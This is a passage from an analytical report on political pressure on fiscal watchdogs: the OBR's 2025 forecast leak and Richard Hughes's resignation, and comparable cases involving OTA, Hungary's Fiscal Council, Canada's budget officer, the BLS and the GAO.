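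The figures in the second row differ because the first investigators had only the records of the company that hosted the OBR's site. That company used another firm, Cloudflare, to keep copies of the site's files on servers around the world. When somebody requests a file, a nearby Cloudflare server can supply its own copy without contacting the host. The OBR had no contract with Cloudflare and had to ask for its logs through the hosting company. Those logs recorded 20,547 complete downloads in the same 32 minutes for which the first investigation had found 43.

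The copies also prevented the OBR from withdrawing the document, because the password and the new name affected only the original. Staff tried to clear the copies at 12:02 and 12:08, but the hosting company's controls could not delete every Cloudflare copy at once. Cloudflare's servers supplied the forecast another 1,869 times after the developer renamed it, the last at 16:16.

The higher download count matters less than it seems to, because only 13 downloads came before Reuters sent its alert and most of the rest were by people who had heard that the document was available. The NCSC agreed with the first investigation about the cause and found no sign of hostile hacking or of anyone at the OBR helping outsiders.

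The March discovery was more damaging because it showed that the OBR had missed an earlier warning. All 16 early downloads of the March forecast happened within 11 minutes, while Reeves was giving her Spring Statement. Reuters has since said publicly that it accessed the forecast early. HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) reproduces alerts that Reuters sent from 12:44, and suggests that nobody noticed because Reeves was already speaking.

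The first investigation had found signs that the person who read the March forecast early might work in the public sector, but the NCSC found no strong evidence of that. The NCSC could not check earlier forecasts because the logs went back only 12 months. The OBR thinks earlier leaks are less likely because it used less predictable web addresses before October 2024.

### The letter about the forecast rounds

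In the last week or two before the Budget, Hughes had drafted a letter to the Treasury Committee to answer the autumn's rumours. It set out the headroom in each forecast round. He discussed it with the Treasury's most senior official, who agreed to its release as long as it did not set a precedent. The OBR meant to send it straight after the Budget, but the leak delayed it until Friday 28 November.

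The letter refuted the claim that the forecast had swung wildly. Headroom improved by £6.7 billion between the first round and the third, from about £2.5 billion below zero to £4.2 billion above it. By comparison, the OBR's borrowing forecast changes by an average of £21 billion between publications, before counting new policies.

It also drew attention to what Reeves had known when she spoke on 4 November. She had stressed the productivity downgrade without mentioning the extra tax revenue from higher wages, and her opponents accused her of inventing a crisis to justify tax rises. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, called on her to resign.

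The Treasury's defence was that £4.2 billion was not really available. The government had abandoned cuts to pensioners' winter fuel payments and to sickness benefits, and the pre-measures forecast did not yet include the cost:

| Step | Headroom in 2029-30 |
|---|---|
| Final pre-measures forecast, 31 October | +£4.2 billion |
| Cost of the abandoned cuts | −£6.9 billion |
| Position before any new decision | −£2.7 billion |
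| Headroom after the Budget | +£21.7 billion |

Miles gave the Treasury Committee similar figures on 2 December. Restoring the £10 billion of headroom from March would take about £13 billion of tax rises or spending cuts, and increasing headroom to a safer £20 billion would take £23 billion. He therefore did not think it was misleading to call the position very challenging. John Glen, a Conservative on the committee, objected that Reeves had not justified her warning that way at the time. Murray maintained that she had said on 4 November that she wanted more headroom.

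The briefing of 13 November is much harder to defend. Miles told the committee that there had been no good news from the OBR in that period and that he did not know where the story had come from. The forecast had not changed since 31 October, so an improvement in it could not have removed the need for an income tax rise. Harriett Baldwin, another Conservative, argued that investors had been trading gilts on a false impression for two weeks. Miles said the OBR had not been particularly concerned about deliberate manipulation, but he did not defend the briefing.

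After the Budget, Reeves said she had kept open the option of raising income tax for much of November because she did not yet know how large the productivity downgrade would be. The shadow Chancellor told MPs this was untrue, in the debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, and the date of the final forecast supports him.

Much of this would have come out without the letter. The OBR always publishes its final pre-measures figure and the date it was completed, so only the figures from the first two rounds were new. But the letter put all the figures in one place, two days after the Budget, when journalists were looking for them.

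### The resignation

Hughes had accepted responsibility from the start. On Budget day Hughes (2025) apologised to the Treasury Committee and announced an investigation, to be overseen by Sarah Hogg, who chaired the OBR's board. He also said he would resign if Reeves lost confidence in him after the investigation had reported, according to PoliticsHome's *Budget Leak Was Worst Error In The OBR's History, Says Investigation*.

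Hogg and Susan Rice, the OBR's other non-executive member, reported on Monday 1 December. They called the leak "the worst failure in the 15-year history of the OBR" and held its leadership over the years ultimately responsible. They described the publishing arrangements as "fragile in relation to the magnitude of the task", which they linked to the office's small size and budget. Hughes resigned that afternoon. He called the early release "a technical but serious error" in his letter, quoted in Scottish Financial Review's *OBR chair Hughes resigns after budget leak scandal* (2025), and said he was leaving to help the OBR move on from it. The Treasury Committee had approved him for a second five-year term only that May.

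The OBR's small size, with about 55 staff and no IT department, only partly excuses the leak. Passwords and unpredictable web addresses cost little, and the OBR used neither. It also spent only £5.99 million of its £6.37 million budget that year, partly because it had no chair's salary to pay for four months.

### Did the government push him out?

There is a strong case that Hughes was simply taking responsibility for a serious failure. The criticism came from the OBR's own board, in an investigation that he had started. The weakness had existed for at least half of his five years as chair, and outsiders had already exploited it once without anyone noticing. LabourList's *After Budget blunder and clashes with Chancellor* (2025) argued that the news about March made his position all but impossible. Even *The OBR has lost the battle, but won the war* (Rea, 2025), which criticised how Reeves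 had treated the office, called the leak "glaring incompetence".

But ministers had reasons to be displeased with the OBR, and the leak gave them an opportunity to criticise it. The productivity downgrade had made the Budget harder, and the letter had put Reeves on the defensive. PoliticsHome reported that the Education Secretary, Bridget Phillipson, had privately criticised the OBR's analysis of spending on children with special educational needs. In his Commons statement on 1 December, Murray defended Reeves's account of the forecast and then turned to the OBR's failure. Two days later the opposition called the resignation "a useful distraction from her own conduct" (Westminster Brief's *OBR*). Murray also rejected a description of the leak as a narrow matter, saying, as the first investigation had, that it showed systemic problems (Parallel Parliament's *OBR* (2025)).

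There is no public evidence that Reeves or anyone else in government asked Hughes to go. The timing looks suspicious because he resigned one working day after the OBR sent the letter, but he had planned the letter before the leak and had promised on Budget day that the investigation would report quickly. The Treasury had agreed to the letter, and Murray said Reeves was content for the OBR to publish it. Reeves (2025) thanked Hughes for his "commitment and integrity" in a reply that did not mention the leak.

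The evidence therefore suggests that Hughes resigned mainly to take responsibility for the leak. The government benefited from his resignation but does not seem to have arranged it. It is impossible to know whether he would have stayed if his relations with ministers had been better. His offer to leave if Reeves lost confidence in him gave her more influence over his future than the law does. The Treasury Committee can veto a chair's dismissal, but this does not protect a chair who feels obliged to resign.

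Nobody lost a job over the other leak, which led to the Financial Times story of 13 November. The Cabinet Office interviewed more than sixty ministers, advisers and officials but did not find the source. The OBR, which explained its failure publicly, therefore faced worse consequences than whoever had privately briefed the press. This does not prove that the OBR was treated unfairly, because its mistake left records and a leak to a journalist may leave none.

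### Publishing on a government website

The NCSC considered four ways to publish future forecasts and recommended GOV.UK, the central government website, which departments regularly use for documents that must stay secret until a set time. Repairing the old site would have been cheaper, but the NCSC thought it too risky for an office without IT staff. The NCSC assessed only security and left the OBR to consider how using a government website might affect its independence.

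When the OBR started in 2010, its founders thought having its own website was important for its independence and visibility. But the Treasury published the March 2026 forecast on the OBR's behalf, under an agreed protocol. The Treasury says this arrangement should not reduce the OBR's independence and gives officials no information they would not already have.

That is probably right about information, because the Treasury sees the forecast in advance anyway. But the arrangement gave a department control over the release of its own watchdog's report. A minister could in theory have delayed an awkward forecast, although everyone knows when it is due and would notice. The risk should shrink once the OBR can itself publish on GOV.UK, which is the long-term plan. The OBR announced in June that it would use both GOV.UK and its own site in the meantime (OBR, 2026).

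The office already depended on the Treasury in less visible ways. Its computers have run on a Treasury network since December 2023, with its files kept separate, and the Treasury handles its payroll, accounts and recruitment paperwork. None of this has obviously affected a forecast. In June 2026 the OBR said that nobody in government had pressed it to change its analysis or conclusions that year. This is reassuring, but it is the OBR's own account, given while it was trying to repair its relationship with the Treasury.

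The OBR also became less open about work in progress. It had published its forecast timetable in advance since October 2022, the month after ministers shut it out of the mini-budget, but it did not publish the full timetable before the March 2026 forecast. The Treasury considered but rejected publishing the pre-measures forecast ahead of the Budget, as the Dutch forecaster does. Officials argued that early publication would feed speculation and deny ministers privacy to make decisions. But keeping the forecast private had not prevented speculation in 2025, and had left the OBR unable to correct it.

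The OBR was more open about interest rates. On 20 February 2026, well before the March forecast came out, it announced which days' rates it had used, according to its *Headline news* (2026). Anyone could then check that it had not picked convenient ones. The OBR reported far less press speculation that spring, but there was also less to speculate about because Reeves had promised no major new policies.

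### One verdict a year

Parliament also changed the OBR's duties. The OBR still publishes two full forecasts a year, but it now judges only once a year, at the Budget, whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules. The change is meant to spare Chancellors from rushing out spring cuts to restore a little headroom, as Reeves did in March 2025.

Reeves announced the change in the same week as the leak, but it was not a punishment, as the International Monetary Fund had recommended something similar in July 2025. That month Hughes had warned that cutting the number of forecasts from two to one would make Britain "one of the least fiscally transparent countries in Europe". The government kept both forecasts, so his objection largely no longer applied.

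Tom Josephs, the third member of the OBR's committee, told MPs that the spring report would still contain the figures behind the fiscal rules. Bobby Dean, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether economists could therefore work out for themselves if the government was on course to meet the rules, and Josephs said yes. Opposition MPs can still use those figures to show that the government is off course in the spring, but after the reform they can no longer quote an official OBR verdict.

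The leak did not lead to a budget cut either. The Treasury had already fixed the office's funding in June 2025 at a flat £6.37 million a year. But with inflation at 2% a year, that sum would be worth about £250,000 less by 2027-28, and Hogg and Rice expect the OBR to have to spend more on digital security.

### A new chair and a new Chancellor

The OBR had no chair for more than seven months. Miles and Josephs ran it together and produced the March 2026 forecast on time. Hogg and Rice said staff morale improved, partly because staff were grateful for how quickly Hughes had acted. But the vacancy left the office short of senior people. The Treasury did not advertise the job until 20 February, and when Rice's term ended on 19 June, only three of the five board seats were filled.

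Later that month Reeves nominated Jonathan Haskel, a professor at Imperial College London, as the next chair (Civil Service World, *Imperial College professor nominated by Reeves as next OBR chair*, 2026). Haskel was an economist who had served on the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates. The Treasury Committee, which was conducting its own inquiry into the OBR, consented in July. The government had chosen the successor to a chair who had embarrassed it, but it could not appoint him without the approval of MPs from several parties.

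Hogg and Rice wanted the new chair to rebuild trust with the Treasury without giving up the OBR's separate identity. They said the office had a "supporting rather than an opposing" role. That fairly describes its legal duties, but it could make a cautious chair reluctant to write a letter like Hughes's. The OBR has said it does not intend to make such letters standard practice.

Reeves left office before she could work with Haskel on a Budget. Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer and made John Healey Chancellor. On 20 July the OBR gave the incoming Chancellor an assessment of the public finances, which it then used as the starting point for its next forecast, according to its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026).

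That forecast, published with Healey's first Budget on 28 October, showed that conflict in the Middle East had cut headroom to £15 billion. Haskel presented the weaker outlook after the Chancellor's speech, and Alencar (2026) led with it in *Healey faces ‘£11bn hole’ as growth slashed and inflation to rise*.

Under a new chair, the office had again published figures unwelcome to a Chancellor, and the government had again based its Budget on them. But Healey could blame a war for the lost headroom, and the forecast did not contradict anything he had told the public. Haskel has not yet faced a situation like Hughes's in November 2025, when the OBR's figures showed that a government briefing was wrong. The Chancellor will also soon have to make another decision about the committee, because Miles's term ends on 1 January 2027.

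## When have official estimators been closed, cut back or bypassed?

The CBO and the OBR were both still publishing unwelcome forecasts in late 2026. Studying only those two would make scorekeepers seem safer than they are, because offices that lose political fights tend to be forgotten. In 2000, President Hugo Chávez closed the Venezuelan congress's three-year-old budget office, which was modelled on the CBO (Kopits 2011, *Independent Fiscal Institutions*). Defeats in the United States, Hungary, Canada and Britain are better documented.

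### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to explain new technologies to its members. OTA had to tell politicians when a plan was unlikely to work, as fiscal scorekeepers do. In 1984 OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles. Carter concluded that the chance of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to serve as a basis for national policy. The Pentagon's missile-defence office wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA had outside experts review it and stood by it.

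The office had a governing board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, an unusual safeguard against charges of partisanship. Congress still closed it after Republicans won both chambers in November 1994. Speaker Newt Gingrich and his colleagues had promised smaller government and wanted Congress to cut its own spending first. OTA cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself, and closing it would let them say they had abolished a whole agency. They also argued that its reports took too long and that other bodies could do the work. The complaint about speed was fair, since many studies took more than a year and a report is of little use to members after they have voted.

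Republicans stopped funding OTA but left the law that created it in place. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, persuaded the House to keep a smaller version of the office, but the Senate would not agree, and OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

A simple explanation for OTA's closure is that few members needed it to get anything done, because no bill had to wait for one of its reports. Closing it also did Republicans no measurable harm, and they kept both chambers at the next election. Some of OTA's admirers see the closure as revenge for the missile-defence paper, but the eleven-year gap makes that doubtful as a main cause.

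OTA never reopened, but the law that created it is still in force, and Congress could revive the office by funding it. House members tried to provide $6 million in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has taken over part of OTA's work and now has a science and technology team.

### Hungary's Fiscal Council

Hungary's Fiscal Council resembled the OBR much more closely. It had three members and its own technical staff, and it forecast the public finances and costed legislation. Parliament created it in November 2008, when the country was relying on emergency loans from the International Monetary Fund and the European Union. Parliament elected the members unanimously to nine-year terms that could not be renewed, so no government could tempt them with reappointment.

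George Kopits, who chaired the Council, writes that members of parliament submitted some 1,400 amendments during the debate on the 2010 budget. The staff selected about 300, costed them in three days and found that most of these broke a rule against measures that add to the deficit. The Council also made the Socialist government drop a plan to stop reporting the profits and losses of state-owned companies. Fidesz, the right-wing party led by Viktor Orbán, passed the same plan after it won the 2010 election.

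MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010) reported that the Council criticized Orbán's first budget but still expected the deficit to fall. The Council complained that the government had not shown how it got from its economic assumptions to its budget figures, and thought the government's projections for later years were far too optimistic about the growth that a new flat income tax would bring.

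A Fidesz member of parliament soon proposed cutting nearly all of the Council's funding. The budget fell from 835 million forints to 10 million, or about $49,000, according to WordDisk's *Fiscal council of Hungary*. The government then passed a law that disbanded the staff and replaced the members with an unpaid chair, the governor of the central bank and the head of the State Audit Office. The new, part-time Council could give a general opinion on the budget but no longer produced forecasts or costed bills. The official reason for the changes was to save money.

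The heads of the British, Dutch and Swedish fiscal offices protested in a joint letter to the Financial Times, and more than 700 Hungarian academics and public figures signed a petition. Neither had any effect on the government, which had enough votes to change the constitution. The government also tried to remove the central bank's governor that year, but failed because the European Central Bank objected that this would break an EU treaty. Kopits argues that only a similar EU rule could have saved the Council.

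Kopits was describing the destruction of his own office, so his account needs checking against others. A post on the economics blog Mainly Macro, *uncertain times in hungary* (2012), agreed that the government had "effectively abolished" the Council. But László Domokos, the head of the State Audit Office, wrote that the Council's mandate had been strengthened. On paper he had a point, because the new constitution let the Council block a budget that broke a limit on public debt. However, Domokos was a former Fidesz politician who now sat on the Council himself. Gábor Horváth, a later chair, also said the Council could block a budget only for breaking the formal debt rule, according to Tóbiás (2026), in *Újabb ütést vitt be a Tisza*.

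Investors seem to have reacted to the attack on the Council. Hungary's borrowing costs had fallen relative to other countries' before the 2010 election, but the gap then returned to its level at the start of the year, while the gap for Britain, which had a new OBR, kept narrowing. The Hungarian government was also taking over private pension funds and imposing special taxes on some industries, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from the attack. The attack did Orbán little political harm. His rule lasted until May 2026, according to WTOP's *Ministers take office in Hungary’s first non-Orbán government in 16 years* (2026).

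The Council has partly recovered. Before the 2026 election, even the reduced body criticised Orbán's government for exceeding its planned deficits, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary’s Fiscal Council warns severe austerity needed after election-year spending binge*. In July the new government, led by Péter Magyar, introduced a bill that would remove the Council's veto but give it its own budget within parliament's. A separate budget would make the Council more secure, although a parliamentary majority could still cut that budget. In October the Council found nothing to object to in Magyar's first budget, according to Index's *A Költségvetési Tanács nem talált kivetnivalót Magyar Péterék 2027-es költségvetési tervezetében* (2026). The new government has therefore not yet had to respond to criticism from the Council.

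### Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer

Canada's Conservatives promised an independent budget officer while in opposition and created the post in 2006, soon after taking power under Stephen Harper. But the officer worked inside the Library of Parliament, which controlled the office's money, and the prime minister could dismiss the officer at any time. Kevin Page, a career civil servant, became the first budget officer in March 2008.

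That October, during an election campaign, Page published an estimate that the war in Afghanistan could cost Canada up to $18 billion by 2011, far more than the government had acknowledged. The following year the Library gave the office about $1 million less than the $2.8 million it had expected. Opposition politicians and the press objected, and the money was eventually restored.

Page's best-known estimate, from March 2011, was that buying and running 65 F-35 fighter jets would cost about $29 billion over 30 years, roughly twice the government's figure. Ministers disputed his method. But in 2012 the auditor general found that the defence department's internal estimate had been $25 billion, while the public figure was less than $15 billion. Accountants hired by the government later arrived at $46 billion, which was higher than Page's figure partly because it covered 42 years. Both reviews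 supported Page's main point that ministers had left out large costs.

Many departments also refused to tell Page how they would carry out the spending cuts in the 2012 budget, so he went to court. In April 2013 a judge dismissed the case as premature but did not accept the government's argument that courts should not hear such disputes. Page's five-year term had ended in March, and by not renewing it, Harper's government got rid of him without a dismissal or a vote. The parliamentary librarian filled in for several months.

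In March 2011 the opposition parties brought the government down for refusing to give Parliament cost figures, including those for the jets. But voters returned Harper with a majority that May, and Page's last two years were the hardest. The dispute led to a larger setback for the government in December 2012, when it had to restart the fighter purchase.

The office recovered under Harper's opponents, Justin Trudeau's Liberals, who had promised to make it independent. A 2017 law took it out of the Library and made its head an officer of Parliament, whom the government can remove only for cause and with Parliament's agreement. The first draft would have required the Speakers of both chambers to approve the office's yearly work plan, but the government dropped the requirement after Page and others objected. The head now serves a seven-year term, according to Parliament Audit's *What the Parliamentary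 Budget Officer Actually Does* (2026).

Its present head, Annette Ryan, has been contradicting another Liberal government. In September 2026 her office found that ministers classified spending inconsistently under their new budget framework, as BNN Bloomberg's *Definitions in Ottawa's budget framework are inconsistent* (2026) reported. In October it published its own baseline in *Economic and Fiscal Outlook – October 2026*, and in November it questioned Prime Minister Mark Carney's promise to spend less and invest more, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Federal government spending up $331.6 billion under Carney, budget watchdog says* (2026). Canada is the clearest case of an office that came back stronger, though its recovery took nine years and a change of government.

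### The mini-budget of September 2022

Liz Truss became British prime minister on 6 September 2022. The OBR had a draft forecast ready for her Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, that day and offered to update it for his first big announcement, but he declined. On 23 September he announced about £45 billion a year of tax cuts, on top of a costly scheme to hold down energy bills, without publishing an OBR forecast of their effect on borrowing. Ministers called the package a "fiscal event" rather than a Budget, which would normally have come with a forecast.

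The interest rate on 30-year gilts rose from about 3.8% the day before the statement to about 5% on 27 September. Moves of that size normally take months. On 28 September the Bank of England promised to buy up to £65 billion of long-dated gilts, and the rate fell by about a percentage point within hours. The Bank eventually bought £19.3 billion.

The missing forecast was only one of several reasons for the rise. Interest rates were rising worldwide, and the tax cuts would have worried lenders even with a forecast. Pension funds then made the fall in gilt prices much worse. Many had borrowed against their gilts to buy more, so when prices dropped, their lenders demanded more collateral. The funds sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down further and led to more demands.

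Bank of England researchers later estimated that this forced selling caused at least half of the fall in gilt prices during the crisis. Truss says the Bank put the share at two-thirds, and she blames regulators for letting the funds take such risks. Her complaint about the regulators is reasonable, but the funds started selling because prices had already dropped sharply after the mini-budget. By the researchers' estimate, up to half of the fall had other causes, including the government's plans and its refusal to let the OBR assess them. Nobody has separated the effects of the plans and the refusal.

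Ministers kept attacking the OBR into October, when Jacob Rees-Mogg, the business secretary, said its forecasting record was not especially good. By then Kwarteng had given in and brought forward the next forecast to reassure investors. Truss dismissed him on 14 October. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the tax cuts three days later, and on 20 October Truss announced that she would resign. The OBR published its forecast alongside Hunt's replacement plans on 17 November, less than eight weeks after ministers had shut it out.

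No other politicians in these cases suffered such severe consequences so quickly. In evidence for the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *The UK’s fiscal framework* (2025), Andy King, a former member of the OBR's committee, called the bond market the "ultimate backstop" that punishes governments for unwise plans. He saw fiscal rules and watchdogs as a way to keep governments from getting that close to it.

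Labour won the 2024 election and that September passed the Budget Responsibility Act, which created the fiscal lock. Kwarteng's tax cuts would have easily triggered it, since its threshold of 1% of GDP was then about £25 billion. Ministers now know that an official estimate will follow cuts of that size, so they gain less by leaving the OBR out. But the Act does not make them wait for the estimate, so a Chancellor could still announce huge tax cuts and investors would have to trade without the OBR's numbers until it had finished its work. A future majority could also repeal the Act.

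### Removing or choosing the head

Two recent American attacks targeted the heads of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures employment and prices, and the GAO, which audits what the government has already done. Neither agency is a fiscal scorekeeper, but both publish official findings that presidents dislike, and a president could use the same methods against a scorekeeper wherever the law allowed it.

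On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Hours later President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and said without evidence that the numbers had been "rigged" to make him look bad. The bureau routinely revises its figures because many employers respond late, although these revisions were unusually large. The commissioner does not compile the figures and sees them only after the staff have finished. The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer by 86 votes to 8, but the law let the president remove her before her four-year term ended.

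William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a persistent critic of the bureau, to replace her. The White House withdrew the nomination in September after economists of various political views objected. Trump later chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist at the bureau.

The bureau still reported weak job growth after the firing. In September, under an acting commissioner, it reported just 22,000 new jobs for August. Its staff evidently went on publishing what they found, and investors went on using the figures. Nothing like the gilt crisis followed, so the dismissal did Trump little harm. Any damage will come later, when an unexpectedly good jobs report makes people wonder whether the commissioner was afraid to publish a bad one.

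The comptroller general, who heads the GAO, is much harder to remove. The term is 15 years, and only Congress can end it early, by impeachment or by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The White House had to wait for Gene Dodaro's term to run out at the end of 2025.

By then the GAO and the Trump administration had been fighting for years. The GAO has repeatedly found that the administration broke a 1974 law by withholding money Congress approved. In September 2026 it said that Trump's cancellation of $810 million in spending was illegal. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, replied that the agency had become "hyper partisan" (Krawzak 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). The administration has dismissed the GAO's findings and also argues that an agency of Congress has no authority over the executive branch.

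On 16 November 2026 Trump nominated one of Vought's deputies, Eric Ueland, as comptroller general. By law a commission of ten members of Congress from both parties should first recommend at least three names. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that considered the nomination, said the commission never met (Bracken, 2026, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*).

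Ueland has relevant experience, including four years running the Republican staff of the Senate Budget Committee, and he told senators he would not be "a stooge" or "a lackey". Rand Paul, who chairs the committee handling the nomination, agreed that the GAO was objective, but said waste had grown because Congress ignored its recommendations. That is a reason for Congress to act on the GAO's reports, but it does not explain why the auditor should come from the office whose decisions the GAO has been ruling illegal.

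The day before the committee voted, 540 former GAO employees sent it a letter of protest. They warned that if one party regards the agency's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss". Their concern applies even if Ueland never alters a report, because Democrats would have reason to doubt any finding that favoured the administration.

The committee approved Ueland by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December, with every Democrat against. The full Senate had not voted by 5 December. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, has blocked the leadership from including Ueland in a single vote on a group of nominees, so senators will have to vote on him separately (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*). John Curtis of Utah, another Republican with doubts, has since accepted Ueland's assurances of independence (Talking Points Memo, 2026, *Curtis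 Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’*).

Republicans have only a few weeks to confirm Ueland, because Democrats take over the Senate in January. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, has promised to return to a bipartisan selection process (Heckman 2026, *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*). If the Senate confirms Ueland first, the rules that shielded Dodaro from presidents will protect Ueland from Democrats until his term ends in about 2041.

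### Where the attacks succeeded

The table compares these cases with the two fights over the CBO. "Tried" means the attempt failed, and a dash means the method played no large part.

| Case | Disputing the record | Alleging bias | Cutting money or staff | Replacing the head | Rival estimates | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, 1995 | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Hungary, 2010–11 | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
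| Canada, 2008–13 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| UK mini-budget, 2022 | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| GAO, 2025–26 | – | Yes | Tried | Pending | – | Yes |
| CBO, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Tried | – | Yes | Partly |
| CBO, 2025–26 | Yes | Yes | – | Tried | Yes | Yes |

The Canadian government withheld data for years, and Kopits says his Council was also denied some official information. Withholding data does not fit any of the six columns, but it is an easy way to weaken an office that depends on ministries for its figures.

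The attackers in Canada and Hungary succeeded because they controlled the office's money or appointments and did not need anyone else's consent. Harper could let Page's term lapse, and Orbán had two-thirds of parliament. Trump could likewise fire McEntarfer alone. In 1995 Republicans needed President Clinton's signature on the spending bill, but he was not going to block it over a $22 million agency. The sponsors of the 2017 amendments against the CBO needed a majority of the House and did not have one. The offices that lost most heavily were not the ones with the worst forecasts. Page's F-35 estimate held up well, and Hungary's Council had hardly had time to build a record.

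Attackers also had an easier time if government could carry on without the office. No American bill needed an OTA report, and Hungary's parliament could pass a budget without the Council's forecast. Senators could bypass the CBO's baseline in 2025 but still needed its calculations. Kwarteng could legally announce his tax cuts without the OBR, but he also needed investors to lend him the money.

New governments were especially dangerous. OTA closed nine months after Republicans took over Congress, the Hungarian Council lost its staff within a year of Orbán's victory, and Kwarteng bypassed the OBR in his third week. A new majority can treat an office as a leftover from its opponents' time in power, and has years before the next election. Kopits therefore thinks an office is not secure until it has criticised governments of different parties over at least two elections. The GAO has done that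 for decades. Its immediate danger comes from a majority that is about to expire but can still fill a 15-year post.

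## What keeps a scorekeeper credible under attack?

An office can keep its budget and director and still lose influence if politicians stop using its numbers. A scorekeeper is credible when people who dislike an estimate keep using it. Some use it because they believe it, and others because they need it even if they don't.

### Both parties expect to need the numbers

A majority that destroys a scorekeeper will miss it after losing an election. If politicians think that far ahead, they will complain about a bad score but leave the scorekeeper alone. The CBO's history before 2017 includes several tests of this idea.

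Douglas Elmendorf, who ran the CBO from 2009 to 2015, told the Treasury Committee in May 2026 about an early test of the office's independence. Democrats in Congress had chosen the first director, so members were surprised when the office published a very negative review of proposals by President Carter, a Democrat. They concluded that the office was serious about being independent.

Robert Reischauer, another director chosen by Democrats, faced a harder test in February 1994. The Clinton administration had promised that its health plan would reduce deficits by almost $60 billion over six years, but the CBO estimated that it would increase them by more than $70 billion. The office also decided that the plan's mandatory premiums belonged in the federal budget, which helped opponents call the plan a huge expansion of government. Democrats were furious and controlled both chambers, but they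 did not dismantle the office. Republicans had gladly quoted Reischauer's analysis, but after winning Congress that November, they replaced him with their own choice, the economist June O'Neill, when his term ended.

In 1995 the two parties fought over whose budget estimates to use. Clinton had based his first budget, in 1993, on the CBO's numbers so that both sides could argue from the same figures. But in 1995 he proposed to balance the budget within ten years using the White House's more optimistic forecast, and the CBO thought his plan would leave deficits of around $200 billion a year. Republicans insisted on balancing the budget in seven years, using the CBO's estimates. The government partly shut down in November 1995, and the deal that reopened it committed both sides to the seven-year goal and the CBO's estimates, though the CBO had to consult the White House and outside experts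 first. In January 1996 Clinton produced a plan that the CBO agreed would balance the budget.

In 1995, House Speaker Newt Gingrich insisted on using the CBO's numbers in budget talks with President Clinton. That autumn, his party closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had given Republicans nothing as useful against a president. By 2017, with a Republican in the White House, Gingrich wanted to abolish the CBO.

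The CBO's 2014 report on the minimum wage angered Democrats, who then held the Senate and the White House. Its central estimate was that a higher minimum would eliminate 500,000 jobs, within a range from almost none to a million. It also estimated that the increase would lift 900,000 people out of poverty. The White House disputed the job losses and publicised the effect on poverty. Three years later, Democrats supplied most of the votes that saved the jobs of the CBO's analysts.

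These episodes fit the theory but also show its limits. The parties protected the office more reliably than its director. Republicans replaced Reischauer in 1995 and Elmendorf in 2015, each time soon after winning control of Congress. The theory also assumes that a majority expects to lose power one day. Viktor Orbán, with two-thirds of Hungary's parliament, had less reason to worry about losing power. And a party on its way out may fill the top job with an ally rather than leave a neutral official in place, as Democrats accuse Republicans of doing at the Government Accountability Office.

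The mechanism is weaker in Britain because opposition parties cannot ask the OBR to cost anything. The CBO works for both the majority and the minority. The Dutch forecaster, the CPB, goes further and costs the election manifestos of parties that ask it to. Laura van Geest, its former director, told MPs that parties compare this to playing football against Germany, since they can lose badly but hardly ever win. They take part anyway because detailed costings make it easier to negotiate a coalition. An outside review of the OBR, which Van Geest also led, advised against costing manifestos in Britain. The people her team consulted feared it would make the office look partisan. Elmendorf was sceptical too, because campaign promises are rarely precise enough to cost and an official who fills in the gaps is making political choices.

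### Rules that depend on the score

Legislators may keep a scorekeeper because their own procedures would stop working without it. The 1995 deal and the Senate's reconciliation rules are examples. Elmendorf told MPs that the legal requirement to score bills after committee approval had been "roughly honoured" for 50 years, although some members do not care what the estimate is.

Procedural rules can require lawmakers to use a scorekeeper's estimates even when they don't trust it. In 2017, Republican leaders who scorned the CBO's coverage estimates still waited for its deficit figures before sending their bill to the Senate. But politicians can change these rules, as senators did in 2025 when they used a current-policy baseline. The CBO remained the scorekeeper, but senators no longer had to follow its own baseline.

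A rule that depends on a forecast makes the forecaster a target. In 1985 Congress set falling limits on the deficit, with automatic spending cuts if official forecasts showed the deficit exceeding them. Elmendorf recalled that the system broke down because forecasting was difficult and unexpected things happened, and that the CBO's forecasts drew particular scrutiny in those years. Congress abandoned the limits in 1990.

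Van Geest sees the same problem in Britain. Dutch ministers must use the CPB's forecast of the economy, but they make their own budget forecast, and the Council of State judges whether they have kept to their rules. If the spending ceiling is 200 and the plans come to 202, the CPB reports the 202 but doesn't judge whether it breaks the rules. The OBR does all three jobs, which makes it hard to remove but also lets a minister short of money blame it for the economic outlook, the budget forecast and the verdict.

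### What investors watch

Governments that borrow heavily have a financial reason to keep an independent forecaster. Andy King, a former member of the OBR's committee, told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that the outlook for the public finances keeps changing, and investors want to know what a Chancellor will do when it worsens. Fiscal rules limit the possible responses, he said, and the OBR then publishes what changed and how the Chancellor responded. After several Budgets, investors can judge how a government is likely to react next time.

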